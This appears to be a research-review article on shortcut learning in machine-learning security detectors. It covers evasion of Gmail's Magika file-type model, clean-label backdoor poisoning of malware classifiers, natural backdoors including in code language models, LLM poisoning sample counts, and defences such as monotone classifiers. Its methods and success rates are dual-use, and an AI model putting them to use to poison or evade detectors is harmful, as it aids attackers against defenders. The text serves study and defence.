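Gmail receives too many files to run its most thorough scanners on all of them. A fast check first looks for signatures, which are patterns from known malware. Other software, which relies partly on a neural network called Magika, then identifies each file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

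Gmail was using Magika with the same parameters Google had released publicly, so the researchers could calculate the network's gradients directly. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file. Changing five bytes made it misidentify 90% of the files in a set covering 113 types, when the researchers ignored whether the files would still work. When they required files of seven common types to remain valid, they needed to change 13 bytes for the same success rate.

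The 90% refers to files that Magika misidentified, not to malware that Gmail delivered. To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues sent one malicious PDF from one of their accounts to another, and it arrived. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs did not detect, and they also had to get around filename rules and other software that identifies file types. Because of the changes this required, some recipients' computers might be unable to open the file. The experiment proves that such an attack is possible, but one file is too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

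Google has since replaced the network in Gmail with a better-defended version. An attacker with extensive resources needed to change 50 bytes to fool this version 20% of the time. The number of bytes is useful for comparing defences, but it isn't a natural limit on the attacker, because malware with a thousand altered bytes is still malware if it runs. Changes to a photograph are more limited, since people can see that something is wrong when too many pixels are altered.

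Magika's failures are adversarial examples, and Nasr and colleagues did not look for a spurious correlation behind them. The Cylance bypass and the first attack on Chrome's filter are better examples of shortcuts, because in both the researchers identified a cue that was associated with benign inputs but did not affect whether an altered input was harmful.

The researchers could study the detector itself in the Cylance, Chrome and Gmail tests. Skylight analysed Cylance's software, Chrome's filters were part of the browser, and Magika, which Gmail uses, was public. An attacker can learn much less about a detector that runs only on a company's servers, but can still send it test inputs or build a substitute.

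### Do criminals use these methods?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that criminals use the methods in such studies. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or calculating gradients.

They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to check them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques known for decades.

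*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites the same data as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques, and describes the 9,000 pages as having evaded a commercial detector. This is a stronger claim than the original account, in which the pages were close to the detector's threshold and went to experts for review. An unusual page also doesn't prove that its creator was trying to evade detection. New phishing pages can differ from old ones for many reasons, and a detector that relies on a shortcut may fail on them even if their creators did nothing to evade it.

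More recent papers mostly repeat the finding that attackers don't use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network attack detectors, cites it and adds practical reasons. Outsiders rarely have access to a detector's gradients, these detectors are not built to answer their queries, and an attacker can't change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. According to the paper, simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the most practical attack. These reasons are plausible, but they also support the paper's argument against expensive defences, and they are not new data on what criminals do.

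Attackers probably choose a method mainly by how much money and effort it takes. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker will choose the working method that takes the least, and that researchers estimating what an attack requires tend to count queries to the detector and ignore human effort. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, and defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. In a 2021 phishing contest, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

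Gmail's scanner may be an exception to this pattern. Nasr and colleagues argue that misleading Magika with gradients would be easier than the usual alternative of disguising malware so thoroughly that a specialised scanner cannot recognise it. They present this as a reason for an attacker to use gradients, not as evidence that anyone has.

The absence of known cases is limited evidence that there are none. An incident database contains only what people notice and report, and a successful evasion may go unnoticed. Even if investigators found the file, they might not be able to tell whether its creator had calculated the changes or found them by trial and error. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

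The finding is less reassuring for shortcuts, because an attacker needs gradients to find many small changes that work together, but a shortcut may depend on a single cue that anyone can add once somebody has found it. The CERT Coordination Center warned that even unsophisticated attackers could use the Cylance flaw on any program they had, without rewriting it. Neither the notice nor the two news reports mention any criminal use of the game's text, but the attack would have suited criminals who prefer simple methods.

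### One model or a whole product

Most of these tests measured whether an altered input got past a static model, which examines a file or page without observing what it does. A security product may also monitor programs as they run, checking, for example, whether they encrypt a user's documents or contact a known criminal server. Adding text from a video game doesn't change those actions, so the monitor can still detect them.

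Suppose an attack gets 85% of malicious files past a product's static model, and the product's behaviour monitor stops 80% of malware that runs, regardless of how the static model classified it. Only 17% of the files would then succeed (0.85 × 0.2), so the attack's success rate against the static model alone would be five times its success rate against the whole product.

This calculation assumes that the layers work independently, but they may not. If the product monitored only programs that the static model found suspicious, all of the 85% would get through. Gmail's design has a similar weakness, because Magika decides which scanner examines a file. An attacker who misleads this relatively simple component may avoid the strongest scanner. An additional layer therefore helps most when another layer's mistake cannot switch it off.

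Behaviour monitors can also have weaknesses. Amich and Eshete evaded five of them by altering numerical features. But an attacker who changes a program's real behaviour has to keep the actions that cause the harm, which leaves less freedom than adding text that never runs.

Layers also make it harder for an attacker to learn what works. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, where every layer combines machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks on a large scale, including attempts to probe the system with many queries, and only a few events reach the deep learning in the last layer. The system uses several layers to make its final decision, which is not immediate. A spammer who needs thousands of test messages to find useful words, as in Lowd and Meek's experiments, might be blocked before finding them and would not know which layer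 had blocked the messages.

These differences explain why Cylance and Skylight's researchers gave such conflicting descriptions of the same flaw. Skylight counted malicious files that the product failed to recognise, while Cylance emphasised that only one component was affected. Neither success rate, 85% or 50%, measures how many of those programs would have done damage on a computer with every protection switched on. The CERT Coordination Center advised customers not to rely on the patch alone and to add detection elsewhere, such as on the e-mail server or the network. It told developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, because it expected learned detectors to remain open to manipulation.

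## Can an attacker plant a shortcut in the training data?

An attacker who can add files to a detector's training data can create a new weakness, whereas evasion exploits weaknesses the detector already has. The attacker does this with a backdoor, a deliberate spurious correlation between a trigger and the label the attacker wants. The trigger is easy to extract and always appears with the same label, and networks tend to learn such features early.

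A calculation with naive Bayes shows how few files an attacker might need. Suppose the training data has 300,000 malicious and 300,000 benign files, and the attacker puts a trigger into 6,000 of the benign ones. The trigger's weight is ln[P(trigger | malicious)/P(trigger | benign)]. After adding one to each count to avoid the logarithm of zero, the weight is ln(1/6,001) = −8.70. In the earlier two-feature example, a malicious file scored 5.14 when both features pointed to malware. Adding the trigger lowers its score to −3.56, so the detector lets it through. About 170 poisoned files would be enough to cancel the 5.14. Neural networks don't add up evidence this way, so only experiments can show how many files a real attack needs.

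### Why malware detectors are exposed

Security companies need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled programs to train a detector, and harmless software is especially hard to cover because it is so varied. Many companies therefore buy files from threat feeds, which accept programs from anyone. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that attackers can submit programs to these feeds too.

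The feeds label each file by running several antivirus engines on it, so an attacker can't choose the labels. This rules out the simplest backdoor, in which the attacker mislabels the poisoned examples. But the attacker can put the trigger into harmless programs, which the engines correctly label benign. If a detector trained on these programs learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software, the attacker can later add it to malware. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. Checking the labels would not expose it, because they are all correct.

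### Using explanations to choose the trigger

Severi and colleagues used SHAP scores to find features that strongly influence the detector's decisions, then chose values for those features in one of two ways. A distinctive trigger uses values that are rare or only weakly associated with either class, so few other training files counteract what the model learns from it. A blended trigger uses a combination of values that already occurs in real benign files, which makes the poisoned files hard to pick out.

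They tested the attack on EMBER (600,000 Windows programs for training), Contagio (10,000 PDF files) and Drebin (about 129,000 Android apps). The last column below covers only malware that the detector caught before the poisoning, so its values would be 100% without an attack.

| Detector | Share of training data poisoned | Features the attacker could change | Malware with the trigger still detected |
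|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (LightGBM), Windows | 1% | any; 8 changed | under 3% |
| Neural network, Windows | 1% | any; 32 changed | 5.1% |
| Decision trees (LightGBM), Windows | 1% | 17 that are editable in real programs | 55.8% |
| Neural network, Windows | 1% | the same 17 | 41.0% |
| Random forest, PDF | 1.5% | 30 editable features | 21.1% |
| Linear SVM, Android | 2% | 30 editable features | 42.9% |

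In the first attack, accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a routine test would have shown nothing wrong.

The Windows results with 17 features are more realistic than those where the attacker could choose any features, because most EMBER features are hard to set to a chosen value in a working program. When the researchers tried to put the triggers into 100 benign and 100 malicious programs, the edit failed on some files because they were too large for the chosen values. Only 61% to 66% of the successfully altered malware still behaved maliciously. An attacker with many files could discard the failures.

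The attack was also weaker when the attacker knew less. One simulated attacker had no access to the detector, knew a fifth of its training data and used a blended trigger limited to the 17 features. Detection of malware with the trigger fell by about 11% when 1% of the data was poisoned and by about 40% when 4% was poisoned.

### Looking for the poisoned files

Severi and colleagues then tried three ways of removing the poisoned files before training. Clustering flags unusually tight groups of files, spectral signatures flag files that lie far out along the main direction of variation in the data, and an isolation forest flags files that are easy to separate from the rest. The table gives the results for LightGBM with 6,000 poisoned files and 17 editable features.

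| Defence | Distinctive trigger: malware detected | Distinctive trigger: poisoned files removed | Blended trigger: malware detected | Blended trigger: poisoned files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 0 | 83.2% | 0 |
| Clustering | 70.6% | 3,372 | 84.3% | 1,607 |
| Spectral signatures | 66.8% | 961 | 79.3% | 328 |
| Isolation forest | 99.2% | 6,000 | 83.7% | 204 |

The isolation forest removed every file with the distinctive trigger, along with about 11,000 harmless files. This worked only because the researchers had first reduced the data to the 32 most influential features, assuming an attacker would target those. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

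No defence worked against the blended trigger. Spectral signatures made matters slightly worse, perhaps because they removed 45,000 clean benign files and left most of the poisoned ones. But the blended trigger did much less damage to begin with, so an attacker in this experiment could not have a backdoor that was both strong and hidden.

That choice now seems less necessary. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on EMBER's 2018 edition and on 64-bit Windows programs from its 2024 edition, again poisoning 1% of the training data. They put the trigger into either random benign files or benign files that resemble malware. Success below means that the clean detector caught a malicious file and the poisoned detector missed it. "Removed" is the share of poisoned files that an isolation forest found.

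| Trigger | Poisoned files | 2018: success | 2018: removed | 2024: success | 2024: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | random | 77.7% | 100% | 15.7% | 100% |
| Rare values | malware-like | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blended | random | 46.9% | 0.1% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Blended | malware-like | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |

The attack was far weaker on the newer data when the trigger was placed in random benign files. Choosing benign files that resemble malware restored its strength, and the blended trigger was then effective and almost undetectable by the filter. Gradient starvation may explain why the choice of files matters. A detector that already classifies a benign file confidently learns little more from it, so a trigger in that file has little influence. A benign file that looks like malware produces a larger error, which the detector can reduce by learning the trigger.

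Utomo and colleagues changed only the numerical features and did not build working programs, so their success rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. The results also varied between runs. The 72.3% is the average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points.

Both studies set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, which may be the wrong measure. For a company that trains on 100 million files, 1% would be a million poisoned programs, which would be hard to submit unnoticed. But *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of poisoned examples was enough for language models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on 20 times more clean data. The naive Bayes calculation is similar, since the trigger's weight depends only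 on the number of poisoned files when the classes are equally large. It is not known whether this also holds for malware detectors, which matters for companies that rely on the size of their training data to protect them.

### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

The blended trigger was hard to find because it already occurred in real files. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

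Researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. The trained model tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when they added a hat. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, so a program that removed these pictures would need some reason to treat them differently from other rare pictures. The researchers also found a trigger that required no poisoning. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball.

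The tennis ball is a weak example, and the hat supports the argument better. A picture with a tennis ball in it does contain a tennis ball, so the model is using a core feature of that class, though it gives that feature too much weight.

If Khaddaj and colleagues are right, every defence depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. They identify four such assumptions in earlier work.

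| What the defence assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network | the attacker designs the trigger to keep them together |
| The trigger is small or has a certain form | the trigger is a larger, natural-looking object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones | the poisoned examples have correct labels |
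| The features needed for good accuracy are too common for the attacker to outnumber | many useful features are rare |

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when the training data contains k other examples with it. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the output. An effective trigger must be strong at some value of k, because the model ignores it when k is zero and obeys it after the attack.

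To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attacks, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. They then removed the 10% of training pictures that seemed to support the strongest feature (20% in one case) and retrained. Across the eight attacks, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell about two to three percentage points.

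In one of the eight attacks, the assumption failed at first because so many pictures contained the trigger that adding one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero. Training each network on 30% of the pictures instead of 50% solved the problem, but the researchers knew which pictures they had poisoned. Without that knowledge, a defender would not know that the setting was wrong.

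The strongest feature may be legitimate rather than planted. For example, Khaddaj and colleagues mention that adding a few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed. They argue that any feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a better trigger, which is a good reason to investigate the feature but not always to delete it. For a malware detector, it might be the only evidence of a new kind of attack.

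### Backdoors that nobody planted

If planted triggers resemble natural features, some natural features should work as triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models that, as far as they knew, nobody had poisoned. They found 315 of these "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. In one image network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network give 94% of the test pictures the label the researchers wanted. In a model that judged film reviews, one word with no bearing on a film's quality reversed the model's verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

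Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, found natural backdoors in language models for program code, across 44 combinations of model, task and target. One task was finding defects in code. The triggers also transferred between models trained on the same data, so an attacker could look for them in a substitute model.

Some of these triggers may not be shortcuts. Both groups searched for whatever changed the model's answers, and this can also turn up patterns that exploit the model's behaviour on unfamiliar input. Chen and colleagues argue that natural triggers are different because they come from correlations in the training data. Their evidence suggests that biased data is one cause and that the training procedure matters little. Tao and colleagues also attribute the triggers mainly to the data, but think that the architecture and training procedure contribute.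 The game text that got malware past CylancePROTECT resembles a natural backdoor, one whose origin is known if the developers' whitelisting did cause it.

In these studies, existing tools performed differently on planted and natural triggers, which is partial evidence against the claim that the two are indistinguishable. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 natural ones. *BaDExpert* (2023) describes a tool that gives inputs a suspicion score. On average, a randomly chosen input with a planted trigger scored higher than a clean one 99% of the time, compared with 92% to 93% for natural triggers. Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers were weaker than planted ones and that inputs containing them were harder to separate from clean inputs inside the model.

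So the planted triggers that researchers usually test differ from natural ones on average. This doesn't refute the claim by Khaddaj and colleagues, which is about what an attacker could do. An attacker who copies a natural pattern gets a weaker trigger that is harder to find, as with the blended malware trigger. The claim seems right for careful attackers, though existing tools may still catch careless ones.

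The same difficulty came up in TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), notes that natural backdoors make it hard to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. The distinction may matter little to a company deciding whether to use a detector, since an attacker can exploit either kind of model. It matters more to an investigator trying to find out whether someone tampered with the data.

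An attacker who trains the whole model can do more. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that work only for someone with a secret key and leave the model looking exactly like an honestly trained one. By contrast, anyone who finds a natural backdoor can use it. These secret-key backdoors are a threat to companies that obtain finished models from others, and cleaning the training data would not remove them.

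### Planted shortcuts as protection

Müller and colleagues' scheme for protecting pictures on websites also relies on planted shortcuts. Of their four signals, they recommend the sensor pattern, which the website's owner varies according to the picture's label. The scheme is meant to ruin ordinary accuracy, which a backdoor leaves intact.

The researchers tried it on 8,000 photographs of ten car models from an online dealer. Accuracy on unprotected pictures fell from 94.8% to 15.2%, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing. On photographs of 20 kinds of clothing, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 34.1%. Fainter or more local signals sometimes had no effect. For example, specks of dust had ruined a classifier of chest X-rays but had no harmful effect on an easier set of ordinary photographs.

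The protection depends on the copier using the labels the owner encoded. Someone who relabelled the cars by colour would weaken the link between pattern and label. Müller and colleagues didn't test a copier who tries to remove the pattern, and they leave that to future work.

A copier with a few clean, labelled pictures could also undo some of the damage to a spoiled model. Earlier work had found that spoiled networks still contained useful features, which a simple linear classifier could exploit with a small set of clean examples. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) compared six other ways of making pictures "unlearnable" by keeping each spoiled network's internal features and training only such a classifier on top of them. How much accuracy this recovered depended on the method used to protect the pictures.

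## Which defences remove a shortcut, and what do they cost?

Developers can counter a shortcut by collecting data in which the correlation behind it no longer holds. If that is impossible, they can change how the model trains, restrict what it can learn, or add other checks alongside it. Some of these defences require developers to know the shortcut in advance, and others reduce accuracy or need more work from human analysts.

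### Collecting the data again

*In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform for repeating a data collection until its faults are gone. Researchers specify an experiment in a few dozen lines of code, and netUnicorn runs it on one or more networks. They train a detector on the collected data, examine it with an explanation tool, trace any shortcut to a fault in the collection, fix the fault and collect the data again.

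This approach was tested on brute-force attacks, in which an attacker tries many common passwords on a website. The training data came from a university network and the test data from machines in several cloud services. Each round used the same four types of model.

| Round | What the detectors mainly relied on | F1 score in training | F1 score on the cloud network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | time-to-live value | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
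| 2 | the server's initial window size | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| 3 | size and variation of packets | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

In round 1, almost all the machines that produced benign traffic had the same time-to-live value, so the detectors treated any other value as a sign of an attack. The researchers used a wider mix of machines in round 2, but this exposed another shortcut, the window size, which is the amount of data a server reports it is ready to receive. A server's window size can reflect overload, but it should be only weakly related to whether a connection is an attack. For round 3, the researchers made the attack tool open a new connection for each password and collected more varied benign traffic.

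Simpler remedies helped less. Collecting twice as much data in the same way left the F1 scores at 0.51 to 0.57 in round 1 and 0.67 to 0.82 in round 2. Deleting the window size from the round 2 data raised two of the models' scores to about 0.9 but slightly lowered the other two, to 0.58 and 0.63. Those two presumably relied on a substitute, as nPrintML did when researchers removed its best features.

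The changes to the experiment took only 10 and 20 lines of code, but someone had to understand the network well enough to see what was wrong. Beltiukov and colleagues do not guarantee that the final detectors are free of shortcuts. They also judged the window size partly by the poor results on the cloud network, so that network was no longer a fully independent test. F1 scores fell to 0.81–0.87 when they switched to another attack tool, and recovered to 0.91–0.96 after they retrained the detectors on both tools.

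The method suits tasks where researchers can produce examples of both classes themselves. It would be much harder to use for malware, because no laboratory can reproduce the variety of harmless software or obtain criminals' new malware on demand.

### Changing what training rewards

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of examples that contradict the shortcut has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

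minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, n_g is the number of examples in group g, the sum covers those examples, and ℓ is the loss on one example.

In the two-feature detector, the files could be split into those the shortcut classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. The original rule makes no errors in the first group and is always wrong in the second, so its worst-group error is 100%. A rule that uses only the core feature has an error of 10% in both groups. Group DRO therefore gives the shortcut no weight. Accuracy on ordinary data falls from 95% to 90%, but it stays at 90% if the shortcut becomes random.

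Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's training loss, can fail when a model memorises its training data. Puli and colleagues' linear model had almost no loss on any training example, even though it relied on the shortcut. In such a model, the worst group's training loss is also close to zero, so group DRO has little to correct.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals or networks, and selects features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. It assumes that the spurious correlation varies between environments while the core relationship does not. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label for 95% of files from one source and 80% from another, while the core feature agrees for 90% of both. The best weight for the shortcut is then ln 19 = 2.94 in the first source and ln 4 = 1.39 in the second, but the best weight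 for the core feature is ln 9 = 2.20 in both, so only the core feature meets IRM's criterion. If the shortcut were 95% reliable in both sources, IRM would have no basis for rejecting it.

Last-layer retraining keeps the network's internal features and retrains only the final layer, on a smaller set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't help. This fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that the final layer was responsible for most of the "forgetting" of core features. Explanation penalties add a term to the loss that grows when the model gives high attribution to parts of the input that a developer has marked as irrelevant, such as the slack bytes of a program file. The penalty has the same weaknesses as the explanations it uses, so it would be little help against a shortcut such as blur.

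| Method | What developers must know in advance |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | the group of every training example |
| IRM | the source of every example, with a correlation that differs between sources |
| Last-layer retraining | the groups in a smaller, balanced set |
| Explanation penalty | which parts of the input are irrelevant |

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared some of these methods on language tasks. Three tasks used pairs of sentences, with separate test sets in which known shortcuts fail. Two others involved classifying online posts, and for these the researchers measured accuracy on the groups of posts that contradict the shortcut. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

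| Training method | Sentence pairs, ordinary test | Sentence pairs, shortcut fails | Online posts, all | Online posts, minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8 | 50.7 | 83.2 | 49.6 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 63.2 | 79.2 | 63.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 87.0 | 62.8 | 80.0 | 63.4 |
| InterpoLL | 87.4 | 67.1 | 81.8 | 67.6 |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining helped about equally. Both lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on sentence pairs but by three to four points on online posts. On another set of stress tests, group DRO raised average accuracy only from 63.1% to 64.7%, so protecting a model against one shortcut may do little for its other weaknesses.

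InterpoLL, a method from Korakakis and colleagues, doesn't need group labels. It trains a small, weak model and treats the examples this model gets wrong as likely exceptions to the shortcut. While training the main model, it mixes the internal representation of each ordinary example with that of an exception from the same class. The researchers report that it tolerates noise in the training data better than earlier methods, but they did not test it on security data. This tolerance would matter for malware, because the weak model's mistakes would include many mislabelled files.

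A comparison on medical images by Müller and Berens (2026), *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, suggests starting with a simpler defence. They trained networks on data where a shortcut matched the label 95% of the time, then tested them on data where the shortcut contradicted the label 95% of the time. The shortcuts were the thickness of handwritten digits, the patient's sex in chest X-rays and an artificial filter applied to eye scans.

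Rebalancing repeats examples from the rare combinations of label and shortcut until the two are no longer correlated. Adversarial learning trains the network so that a second classifier cannot recover the shortcut from its internal features. The other methods divide those features into one part for the disease and one for the shortcut. They then minimise

classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two parts, D measures how strongly they depend on each other, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the network scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%.

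| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversarial learning | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance-correlation penalty with rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 98 | 85 | 97 |

Rebalancing alone achieved most of the improvement, and on chest X-rays the more elaborate methods added at most one point, well within the variation between runs. However, the penalties removed more of the shortcut from inside the network. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still tell from the disease features, with 80% accuracy, whether an eye scan had the filter. Adding the distance-correlation penalty reduced this to 55%.

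Every method in this comparison needed the shortcut's value for every training image. Müller and Berens mention group DRO, IRM and explanation penalties but do not test them. On the digits, none of the tested methods helped much unless the correlation was above about 85%, so labelling a weak shortcut may not be worth the work.

### Why surviving a natural shift is not enough

These training methods prepare a model for changes like those in its developers' data. Group DRO protects listed groups, and IRM rejects features whose link with the label has varied. But an attacker can use a feature whose link with the label has never varied because nobody has tried to break it.

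A trusted digital signature is meant to show which registered business produced a program, so it is good evidence that the program is harmless. If signatures had been equally reliable at every company and in every year, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) would keep them at full weight. But Microsoft reports that attackers have used trusted certificates to sign malware such as LockerGoga, which encrypts a company's files and demands a ransom. In many such cases, the attackers got their certificates by posing as legitimate businesses.

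The difference also appears in the mathematics. Group DRO takes the worst case over a short list of groups. Protection against evasion requires the worst case over everything an attacker could do to each file:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max over x′ in A(xᵢ) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), yᵢ)

where A(xᵢ) contains every version of file xᵢ that the attacker could produce. If an attacker can add or leave out each of 100 harmless pieces of content, every malicious file has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, more than 10³⁰. A detector could recognise nearly all of them and still be useless, because the attacker will send one that it misses. In a natural shift, by contrast, such a version would hardly ever turn up.

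*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that detectors which read a list of features from a program without running it still cope best with changes in malware over time, but attackers can evade them by adding harmless-looking content. Resistance to attackers doesn't guarantee resistance to natural change. Earlier detectors designed to withstand added content used only the features in their original training data, so they couldn't use any that appeared later.

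### Detectors that added content cannot fool

A monotone classifier rules out evasion by addition without having to train on any examples of it. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, define it as follows. Let x be a list of numbers describing a file, and write x ≤ x′ if no number in x′ is lower than the corresponding one in x. A classifier f is monotone if

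x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

If 1 means that a feature is present and 0 that it is absent, adding content can only change zeros to ones. The altered file x′ therefore satisfies x ≤ x′ and scores at least as high as the original file x. If the detector flagged the original, it must also flag the altered file, however much content the attacker adds and even if the attacker knows every parameter of the detector.

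A linear detector is monotone if none of its weights is negative. In the earlier spam example, the lowest weight a monotone filter could give the nine harmless words is zero, so the message's score would stay at +4 or rise.

The same restriction works for a neural network whose activation functions never decrease as their input increases. If no weight is negative, raising an input cannot lower any neuron's output, including the final one. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) starts with such a network, which fully resists additions, then loosens the restriction to recover some accuracy. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also reports much greater robustness with some loss of accuracy.

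The guarantee depends on choosing features that attackers can change in only one direction. Incer and colleagues kept eight of the 13 feature categories from an earlier detector, one of them only in part. They kept the list of functions a program imports because an attacker can easily add functions, but malware needs some of the existing ones to work. They dropped the internet addresses a program contacts and the descriptive data in its header, which an attacker can change at will. Cylance's patch also removed features that were easy to alter, but it gave no guarantee for those that remained.

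A monotone classifier can still use evidence that a file is harmless if attackers cannot fake that evidence. Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures because they thought malware authors would struggle to get one. The signed malware Microsoft describes shows this assumption can fail, and Microsoft's own monotone models ignore certificates.

### What a monotone detector gives up

The detector must ignore any evidence of harmlessness that an attacker can add, because the attacker could otherwise use it to clear a suspicious file. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows more generally that any detector robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. The restriction is therefore inherent in this kind of protection, whichever design is used.

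The loss matters most when harmless and malicious programs do similar things. A remote-support program and a spying program may both capture the screen and send it over the internet. An ordinary detector can recognise the support program by its help pages and visible menus. But if the support program also has all the spying program's features, a monotone detector must give it at least as high a score, so it either raises a false alarm on the support program or misses the spying program.

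Incer and colleagues trained and tested their detector on more than a million programs. It detected 62% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier therefore detected about 71% if the difference is relative, or 75% if it is in percentage points. That classifier also used features that Incer and colleagues had removed from theirs as unsafe, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from monotonicity alone.

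Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. They detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both. According to the company, one of the monotone models protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches. This suggests that the monotone models are a useful addition, but Microsoft gives no false-positive rate with the figure.

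Combining a monotone model with ordinary ones can weaken its guarantee. If the system blocks every file that any model flags, a file the monotone model flags stays blocked whatever the attacker adds. If the system weighs the models' scores together, added content could lower the ordinary models' scores enough to outweigh the monotone model's score. Microsoft says it combines its models in "stacked" ensembles, in which a further model usually learns how to weigh their outputs. The protection then depends on whether that further model is also monotone.

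A monotone detector also keeps some shortcuts. It cannot treat text from a video game as proof that a file is harmless, but it can still treat an unusual compiler as a sign of malware and raise false alarms. Monotonicity does not help when attackers remove or hide a suspicious feature, as in the altered Heartbleed attacks.

Added content can still get past a carelessly designed monotone detector. If a feature measures the share of a file that looks suspicious, padding the file lowers that share, so the detector should use absolute counts. Similarly, if a detector reads only the beginning of a file, content added near the start can push the malicious part past the point where the detector stops reading.

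Herzog and colleagues say they have avoided most of the loss in accuracy with MalSets, a detector for Android malware. They first show that the usual detectors add up a list of numbers for each feature of an app, so a harmless feature with negative numbers can cancel a suspicious one. MalSets keeps only the largest value in each position. If S is the app's set of features and o is the added set, then

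rⱼ(S ∪ o) = max(rⱼ(S), rⱼ(o)) ≥ rⱼ(S)

where rⱼ is the value in position j. A last layer without negative weights turns these values into a score, which therefore cannot fall.

Suppose a suspicious feature has the value 3 in one position and five harmless ones each have −1. The six values add up to −2, but their maximum is still 3.

MalSets also converts the name of each feature into numbers with a general text model, so it can use names that were not in its training data. This matters because 85% of the distinct feature names in the test period did not appear in the training year. All 224,965 apps in the data came from Google Play, which avoids the market shortcut that Arp and colleagues found.

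The simulated attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None of the five types of attack evaded MalSets, and the researchers report that it performed as well as the best ordinary detectors when nobody was attacking. The mathematics guarantees the result for added content, so the claim about ordinary performance most needs an independent check. The better performance presumably comes from using more of the suspicious evidence, because harmless features still cannot lower the score. The study did not test attacks that remove or disguise features.

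### Using several detectors

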